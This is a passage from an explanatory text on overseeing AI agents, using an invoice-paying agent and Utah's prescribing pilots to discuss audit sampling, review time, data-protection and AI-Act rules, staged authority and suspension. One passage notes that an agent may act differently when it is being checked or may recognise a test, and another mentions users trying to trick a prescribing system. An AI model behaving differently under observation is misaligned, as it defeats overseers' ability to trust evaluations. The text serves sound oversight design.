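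Checking review time takes less work. The accounts manager has time for 24 full reviews a day, so if the log shows that she approved all 200 invoices on her list in one day, at least 176 did not get a full review. Time is less reliable for judging individual cases, because an expert may need only a minute for a familiar supplier, and an invoice can stay open on a screen through lunch. A more informative check compares her time on invoices whose documents agree with her time on those whose documents conflict. If she spends 15 seconds per invoice on both kinds, she probably isn't reading them.

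The company can also measure how much the agent's recommendation sways her. It could take 400 disputed invoices and hide the recommendation from her in a randomly chosen 200. Suppose her decision matches the agent's in 80% of cases when she can't see the recommendation and 97% when she can. Seeing it then changed her decision to match the agent's in about 17 cases out of 100, plus or minus about six. This is close to a direct measurement of the agent's real authority. That influence may be harmless if the agent was right in most of those 17 cases, so the company should also compare the accuracy of the two groups.

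### Checking the cases nobody reviewed

These tests cover only cases that reach a manager. To find missed escalations, the company also has to check a random sample of the cases the agent handled alone. If the agent escalates 500 invoices a month, those are the other 9,500. Someone should decide each sampled case without seeing what the agent did, or the reviewer could end up rubber-stamping the agent's decisions too.

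Suppose the checkers look at n cases and find no errors. This doesn't prove that the error rate is zero, but it does make a high rate unlikely. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

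p ≈ 3/n.

By the formula Lonkar uses, a company needs about 300 error-free cases to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The 750 cases in the register give a limit of 0.4%. "95% confident" means that if the true error rate were at or above the limit, a sample of that size would be error-free no more than 5% of the time.

The limit rises quickly once errors appear. For small error rates, the numerator is 3.0 with no errors, 4.7 with one, 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three. One error in 300 cases raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

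Even if a sample of 300 payments contains no errors, the true error rate could still be close to 1%. At 1%, 95 of the month's 9,500 payments would be wrong, costing $190,000. Reviewing all 9,500 would cost the same amount, so 300 clean cases are just enough to show that reviewing everything would probably not pay. More generally, if a review costs c and an error costs L, reviewing every case pays only when the error rate is above c/L. To show that the rate is below c/L, the company needs 3L/c clean cases, which cost 3L to check. The evidence needed to stop reviewing a type of payment therefore costs about as much as three wrong payments, here $6,000, whatever each review costs.

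The 3/n rule also assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they catch only a share s of errors, the limit becomes 3/(sn). Checkers who catch 80% would need 375 clean cases instead of 300 to show a rate below 1%. The company should plant errors in the audit sample as well, to estimate s.

Two other mistakes can make the result look better than it is. The first is to apply the error limit for the whole sample to a small group of difficult cases. If only 15 of the 300 sampled invoices involve disputed deliveries and none of the 15 contains an error, the upper limit on the error rate for disputes is still about 18%. The company should draw a separate sample of disputes. The second mistake is to repeat the test until a sample contains no errors. If the true error rate is 1%, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors, but the chance that at least one of 12 monthly samples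 contains none is about 45%. The company should judge the agent on all 12 samples.

### What the law counts as human involvement

Some laws also require companies to establish whether a person really decided. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company can avoid these restrictions by involving a human, which tempts companies to add one who does nothing. According to the ICO's 2019 summary of European regulators' position, reviewers must not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation, and must have the authority and competence to go against it.

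In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, applicants could lose their protection simply because one firm calculated the score and another sent the refusal. The Court looked at what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, even though the bank had formal authority over the loan.

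The UK has since replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, do not apply to earlier decisions, and replace a general ban with safeguards. A company may now make most significant decisions without a human, but it must inform the person affected, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

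The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out what meaningful human involvement requires. The reviewer should consider the decision while this can still affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have the authority to change it, understand the system and its limits, and take the relevant information into account. This should happen for every decision about a person before the company applies it, and the company should record how the reviewer took part. Ad hoc spot checks aren't enough because unchecked cases have no human involvement.

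The following results show how these criteria apply to the ways an agent and a manager can divide a decision that significantly affects a person.

| Arrangement | Meaningful human involvement? |
|---|---|
| Prior approval, with a real review | Yes |
| Prior approval, with rubber-stamping | No |
| Later veto | No, because the decision takes effect before anyone reviews it |
| Agent gathers evidence and a person decides | Yes, if the person weighs the evidence |
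| Agent may grant, only a person may refuse | For refusals, but not for the requests the agent grants |
| Agent acts alone, with random checks | No |
| Software applies a simple rule that a person has set | The person who set the rule made the decision |

Random checks are the best way to find the agent's error rate. But they don't turn the agent's decisions into human decisions, so a company that relies on random checks also needs the legal safeguards.

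The ICO found that employers often misjudge which of these arrangements they have. Most of those it spoke to about automated recruitment tools believed that their managers made the decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a case in which software rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review them all. In practice, the manager reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The successful candidates receive a human decision, but the red ones receive an automated one, even though a person clicked to reject them. Average review time across all candidates would hide this, so the employer should compare review times for each colour.

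These UK rules are still developing. The ICO's call for evidence on agents isn't binding, but it will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026). Courts will have to take the finished code into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's 13 November report on online advertising, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. However, it states clearly that a company remains responsible for personal data when an agent does the work.

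Much of this won't affect the invoice company, because data protection law protects people and most of the company's suppliers are businesses. But refusing an invoice from a self-employed translator who depends on the company for most of her income could affect her finances seriously enough to count as a significant decision. The company could escalate refusals of sole traders' invoices to a manager, but this would have legal effect only if the manager read the documents.

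### Oversight and logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Systems that pay suppliers are not on the list. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

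These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as lifts. A system already in use before the date that applies to it will be exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A company that replaces the model behind its agent every few months may lose that exemption.

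The wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26 did not change. However, the amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), let the European Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 14, where product-safety law already gives at least equal protection. This new power does not cover Article 26. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the EU's legislative process as of 1 July 2026, after disagreement about its content had delayed a vote.

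Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to an employer in the EU that uses AI to reject job applicants, so the employer can't wait until December 2027 to find out whether its managers read the applications. The employer may also need to keep logs for longer than the six-month minimum, because an applicant could bring a discrimination claim later than that.

### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore's IMDA published a framework for AI agents. It is guidance rather than law, and covers ordinary business agents, such as one that pays invoices. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI), lists the framework's four parts: limiting an agent's powers and access in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls throughout the agent's life, and informing and training its users.

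The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advises companies to give each agent a unique identity tied to the user or agent that supervises it. Companies should also divide responsibility among decision-makers, product teams and security teams, and set suppliers' duties by contract. They should define the checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, and regularly audit whether that oversight works.

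According to Fintech News Singapore, the audits exist because people may place too much trust in a system that has performed reliably. An accounts manager who has approved 2,000 correct payments in a row can reasonably expect the next one to be correct, so she has little reason to open the delivery note. Her approval record would look the same if she had stopped checking months ago, so the company would need to plant some errors to find out whether she still checks.

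## Widening and withdrawing an agent's authority

When the invoice agent's grant expires on 30 June, the company has to decide whether to let it do more, the same or less. If the manager who reviews its proposals is always right, letting the agent pay alone becomes cheaper once its error rate is below 1%, which by the 3/n rule takes about 300 clean cases to show. The same rule shows how fast a payment limit can rise. A review that costs c is worthwhile only for payments above c divided by the error rate, so n clean cases support a limit of

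c/(3/n) = cn/3.

If a review costs $20, each additional case reviewed without an error raises the agent's limit by about $6.67, which is $20 divided by 3. If one of the cases turns out to be wrong, the divisor rises from 3 to 4.7, and the limit falls to about $4.26 for each case reviewed.

| Cases reviewed | Limit if all were right | Limit if one was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $670 | $430 |
| 300 | $2,000 | $1,280 |
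| 750 | $5,000 | $3,190 |
| 1,500 | $10,000 | $6,380 |

One mistake therefore cuts the limit by about 36%. The calculation assumes that the agent is as accurate on large invoices as on small ones, so the company should review a separate sample of larger invoices before it raises the limit.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing this kind of staged authority in medicine. In October 2026, it began letting software from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. The app photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits this permission to 12 months and to the services in Nolla's proposal, and requires all parties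 to agree in writing to any change.

In Utah's pilot of AI software that issues initial prescriptions, a physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions, reviews the next 400 decisions after the software makes them, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out stricter conditions. In the first stage, two physicians must independently approve every prescription. A company can apply to move on only after its software and the physicians have agreed at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and the software has missed no "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy, severe acne or being under 18 that require it to block or refer a patient. In the last stage, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The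 press may be describing Nolla's own schedule and the office its general policy, but the difference matters because 100 cases are too few to establish much.

| What a clean record would show | After 100 cases | After 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible error rate | 3% | 0.6% |
| The same, if reviewers notice only 80% of errors | 3.75% | 0.75% |
| Chance of never having seen a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
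| Highest plausible share of hard stops missed, if 2% of patients have one | 78% | 26% |

Five hundred cases without an error would be good evidence that the software seldom makes ordinary mistakes. They would be much weaker evidence that it catches hard stops, or reasons for refusal, because only about ten of the patients would have had one. Utah also has outside auditors stress-test the software's guardrails, which is a better way to check. If the software were tested on about 300 invented patients who each had a hard stop and it missed none, the upper bound on its miss rate would fall to 1%.

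The 95% rule allows some disagreement. If physicians would agree with the software 93% of the time in the long run, the software has a 29% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 cases, but only about a 4% chance over 500.

A disagreement between software and a physician isn't always the software's mistake. In an earlier Utah pilot, software from Doctronic renews prescriptions. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with Doctronic's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other. If two physicians agree in 92% of cases, software as good as either of them would normally miss a 95% agreement target, so somebody has to examine the disagreements. About three months into the pilot, Doctronic had rated the reported disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office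 of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

Utah has since changed how Doctronic qualifies for more authority. The software could originally leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications must reach 250 separately, and the office must still approve the move. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, 25 error-free cases in one group would have been consistent with an error rate as high as 11%. With 250 error-free cases in the group, that limit falls to 1.2%. Similarly, a good record on packaging should not qualify an invoice agent to settle freight disputes.

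### Starting with a small group

MIT CISR reports that One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company, introduces agents to small groups of customers, checks the results and then expands. This limits how many customers an agent's mistake can affect. Suppose an agent quotes the wrong price to everyone on an old phone plan that 5% of customers have. It would misquote ten people in a trial group of 200, but 50,000 in a group of a million if no one stopped it first.

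In Utah's first stage, physicians can catch a mistake before it reaches a patient. If a company instead limits the agent to a small group of customers, some of them suffer from its mistakes, but the company sees what happens to them, including consequences a reviewer might not foresee. A company can combine the two approaches by reviewing every decision for the first group of customers and only a sample for the second. It should choose the groups at random, because volunteers and long-standing customers may have simpler problems than everyone else.

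No trial could show that an agent meets One NZ's rule of never getting a customer's price wrong, because even a sample with no errors is consistent with a nonzero error rate. It would be safer to have the billing system supply every price and prevent the agent from changing it. MIT CISR doesn't report the size of One NZ's groups or the results the company requires before expanding, so it isn't clear how strong the company's evidence is.

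### When old evidence stops counting

If a software supplier replaces the model behind the invoice agent, the company can test the new model on the 750 old invoices. It already knows the correct decisions for these, so it pays only for the computing. The test shows whether the new model reads invoices as well as the old one, unless somebody has adjusted its instructions to suit those invoices. It shows less about how the model will handle obstacles in live work, so the company could lower the limit to $2,000 until it has 300 new clean cases.

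The agent's overall error rate can rise because the mix of invoices changes, even if its error rate on each type stays the same. Suppose it gets 0.2% of packaging invoices and 3% of freight invoices wrong. If freight makes up 5% of the total, the overall error rate is 0.34%. If the company opens a second warehouse and freight rises to 30%, the rate becomes 1.04%, and paying without review no longer saves money on average. The company could set a trigger on the mix of invoices as well as on the error rate.

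Rare large losses are harder to detect. If one payment in 5,000 loses $500,000, the average loss is $100 per payment, five times the cost of a review. But a sample of 300 has a 94% chance of containing no such payment, and the company would need about 15,000 clean cases to show that the rate is below one in 5,000. It can't wait for that much evidence, so it has to prevent the loss with a hard limit on payment size.

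An agent may also behave differently when somebody is checking. If the company tells the agent during a trial that a manager will approve every payment, removing that sentence from its instructions afterwards could make it more or less careful. The agent could also recognise a test from details such as implausible supplier names. The company should therefore use the same instructions before and after it widens the agent's authority, and choose which payments to check only after the agent has decided.

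Fraudsters also have more to gain from deceiving an agent once it can pay $5,000 without approval. Outside testers found potential weaknesses in Doctronic's system when users tried to trick it, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the system's guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. A clean record with honest patients or suppliers doesn't measure the risk from people who try to deceive the agent.

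### Adjusting authority continuously

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, replaces fixed stages with a weight that software recalculates for each decision. The AI supplies three things: probabilities for conditions that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a market is entering a crisis, a recommended action, and its stated confidence. The organisation also has the AI's track record and a recommendation from a reference process that it has validated independently. It then carries out

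w × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − w) × (reference recommendation),

where w is between 0 and 1. If the AI recommends holding 80% of a fund in shares, the reference process recommends 40%, and w is 0.25, the fund holds 50%. This suits investments better than invoices, since paying a quarter of a fraudulent bill is still a mistake. For the invoice agent, w would have to mean something like the share of invoices it may decide alone.

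The software uses Bayes' rule to update what the organisation believes about the hidden conditions. Suppose the invoice company puts the chance that fraudsters are targeting it at 10%, and the AI's reading of this week's invoices points to an attack with a probability of 70%. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.7 and 0.9 by 0.3, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives a 21% chance of an attack. The software then calculates a measure that Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

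H(1 + D)C.

H is the belief's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, D is how far the belief has just moved, and C is the expected loss. In this example, the measure more than triples if only an attack would cause a loss. The software chooses the w with the best expected results over time, after subtracting several penalties. One penalty is proportional to w times Belief-at-Risk, so the AI normally gets less authority in riskier situations. The others are for ordinary risk, departures from the reference recommendation, and intervention.

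H is zero when the organisation is certain of something, even that it is under attack. Belief-at-Risk is therefore only about half as high when the chance of an attack is 99% as when it is 21%. Dixon allows for other formulas, and a company would be wise to choose one whose result doesn't fall as trouble becomes certain.

Dixon separates the AI's stated confidence from trust because a model can be confident and wrong. In one test, changing only the stated confidence left w at 0.76. Improving the AI's evidence while holding its stated confidence fixed raised w from 0.26 to 0.76. The first result follows almost directly from the assumptions, which hold fixed everything else that could affect w. The separation is also incomplete, because the AI's probabilities for the hidden conditions also express how sure it is, and an overconfident AI can still gain influence through them.

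Dixon compares this policy with five alternatives: a fixed weight; a confidence threshold; a rule based only on the AI's past reliability; "Bayesian shrinkage", which pulls decisions towards the reference process; and a rule modelled on SR 11-7, American bank regulators' guidance on managing model risk. The scores below are averages over 100 simulations for each type of AI, and higher is better.

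| Quality of the AI | Best policy | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor | Bayesian shrinkage (−0.0016) | Dixon's policy (−0.0022) |
| Unstable | Dixon's policy (0.0482) | SR 11-7 style (0.0389) |
| Improving | Dixon's policy (0.0557) | SR 11-7 style (0.0077) |
| High | Dixon's policy (0.0472) | SR 11-7 style (−0.0042) |

A company doesn't need an elaborate method to ignore an AI that is reliably bad. The results in the other three rows are less impressive than they look because the score rewards the kind of caution that Dixon's policy is designed to optimise. When Dixon ranked the policies by risk-adjusted investment returns, this policy only tied for first with the confidence threshold.

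Like insurance, the policy limits losses when the AI fails but reduces returns when it performs well. In simulations of an AI that suddenly fails, it reduced the largest fall in the investment's value from 35% to 12.5%. With an excellent AI, it cut annual growth from 8.9% to 6.1%. Dixon also replayed historical market data with stored AI outputs, some of them deliberately degraded. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, improved from 0.83 to 0.99 when the AI was unreliable and fell from 1.56 to 0.39 when it was reliable. None of these tests involved an organisation running live agents, so they can't show how staff or suppliers would respond to authority that changes from one decision to the next.

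### Suspending an agent and keeping the work going

A suspension stops an agent while somebody finds out what went wrong, and a withdrawal ends all or part of its authority. Utah provides for both in advance. After a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and autonomous prescribing pauses while physicians go back to reviewing everything. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can also end a pilot at any time and for any reason. Otherwise, the pilot lapses after 12 months, though the company may apply for up to two one-year extensions. The state can also withdraw part of an agent's authority, as it did when it removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of drugs that Doctronic's software may renew.

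People who notice a danger may have no authority to stop it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) on the grounds that a physician still reviewed every renewal, and added that the board's role is advisory. The refusal is reasonable if those reviews are thorough, but its main argument will no longer apply once physicians check only a sample. The state could then let the board order a two-week return to full review, while keeping the decision about what happens next.

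The invoice company could divide the right in the same way. The accounts manager, the treasury team or an automatic check could suspend the agent, but only the finance director could restore it. A short suspension usually costs little even if it was unnecessary, but restoring a faulty agent could cost a great deal. Whoever suspends the agent must also block its login and cancel the payments it has already scheduled, or money will keep going out after the agent has stopped.

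When the company withdraws the agent's authority, it needs another way to handle the invoices. About 500 arrive each working day, and the accounts manager can review 24. The company could suspend only the affected type of invoice, review the others in order of due date, or go back to the previous model if the evidence for it still applies. It could also have ordinary software pay small invoices that match exactly. Utah's plan has the same weakness. If Nolla's software wrote 1,000 prescriptions a day, returning to full review by two physicians would require 2,000 reviews a day, which would in practice close the service. A company should therefore not give an agent more work than it can take back or safely leave undone.

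### Amazon's tighter approvals

After an incident in December 2025 at AWS, its cloud computing business, Amazon introduced safeguards that included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) covered a Financial Times report about the incident, which involved Kiro, an AI coding tool. Amazon denies that an AI agent was to blame. AWS told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that the interruption affected only the service customers use to track their costs. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't specified who counted as a peer or whether the peer review requirement covered access by agents.

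Amazon disputes a second reported change. In March 2026, the Financial Times obtained an internal email and a briefing about further outages. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. In Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026), Amazon said that it had no such requirement and that none of the incidents involved code written by AI. In a later correction, Amazon said that only one had involved AI tools, and that its systems had let an engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

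Amazon says the problem was excessive permissions, as at PocketOS. If so, peer review of access makes sense, but narrower permissions would give similar protection without taking up a colleague's time. Senior approval of every AI-assisted change would take much more time. If 100 engineers each made five such changes a day and each approval took 20 minutes, the approvals would occupy about 21 senior engineers full time.

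### Reacting to one mistake or waiting for more

With a 0.4% error rate, an agent that handles 9,500 invoices a month without human review will make about 38 wrong payments a month. If the company withdraws the agent's authority after any single mistake, the agent will probably lose it within days. The kind of mistake matters more than whether one occurred. The company accepted the risk of misread digits when it set the agent's payment limit. But a single payment above that limit is reason enough to suspend the agent, because it shows that the software enforcing the limit doesn't work.

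For ordinary mistakes, the company can count errors in its random checks. Suppose it checks 300 payments a month and suspends the agent if it finds four errors. If the agent's error rate is still 0.4%, the chance of reaching four in a month is about 3%, so the company would have a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If the error rate has risen to 3%, the chance is 98%.

But waiting for the fourth error is expensive. At a 3% error rate, the agent makes about 14 wrong payments each working day, which together cost $28,500. The checkers would need about nine working days on average to find four errors, and by then the company would have lost roughly $250,000.

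Whether to stop sooner depends on the cost of stopping. Let g be the probability that something is seriously wrong, X the daily loss if it is, and S the daily cost of a suspension. Suspending the agent is worthwhile when

gX > S.

Most invoices aren't due for weeks, so holding them for a day might cost only $1,000 in lost discounts and phone calls. With X at $28,500, a 4% probability of a serious fault justifies suspending the agent. After two weeks, many invoices are overdue, suppliers are withholding deliveries, and S might be $10,000 a day. The company should then keep the agent suspended only if the probability of a serious fault is above 35%. A weak suspicion can therefore justify a short suspension while the company finds out whether it needs a longer one.

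Managers may also overreact to a vivid failure, as the weaker bail judges did after an unrelated arrest. Approvals that a company adds after an incident should therefore have an expiry date. If reviewers find no errors in the first 300 cases under a new approval step, the company has spent $6,000 and has evidence that would justify removing the step.
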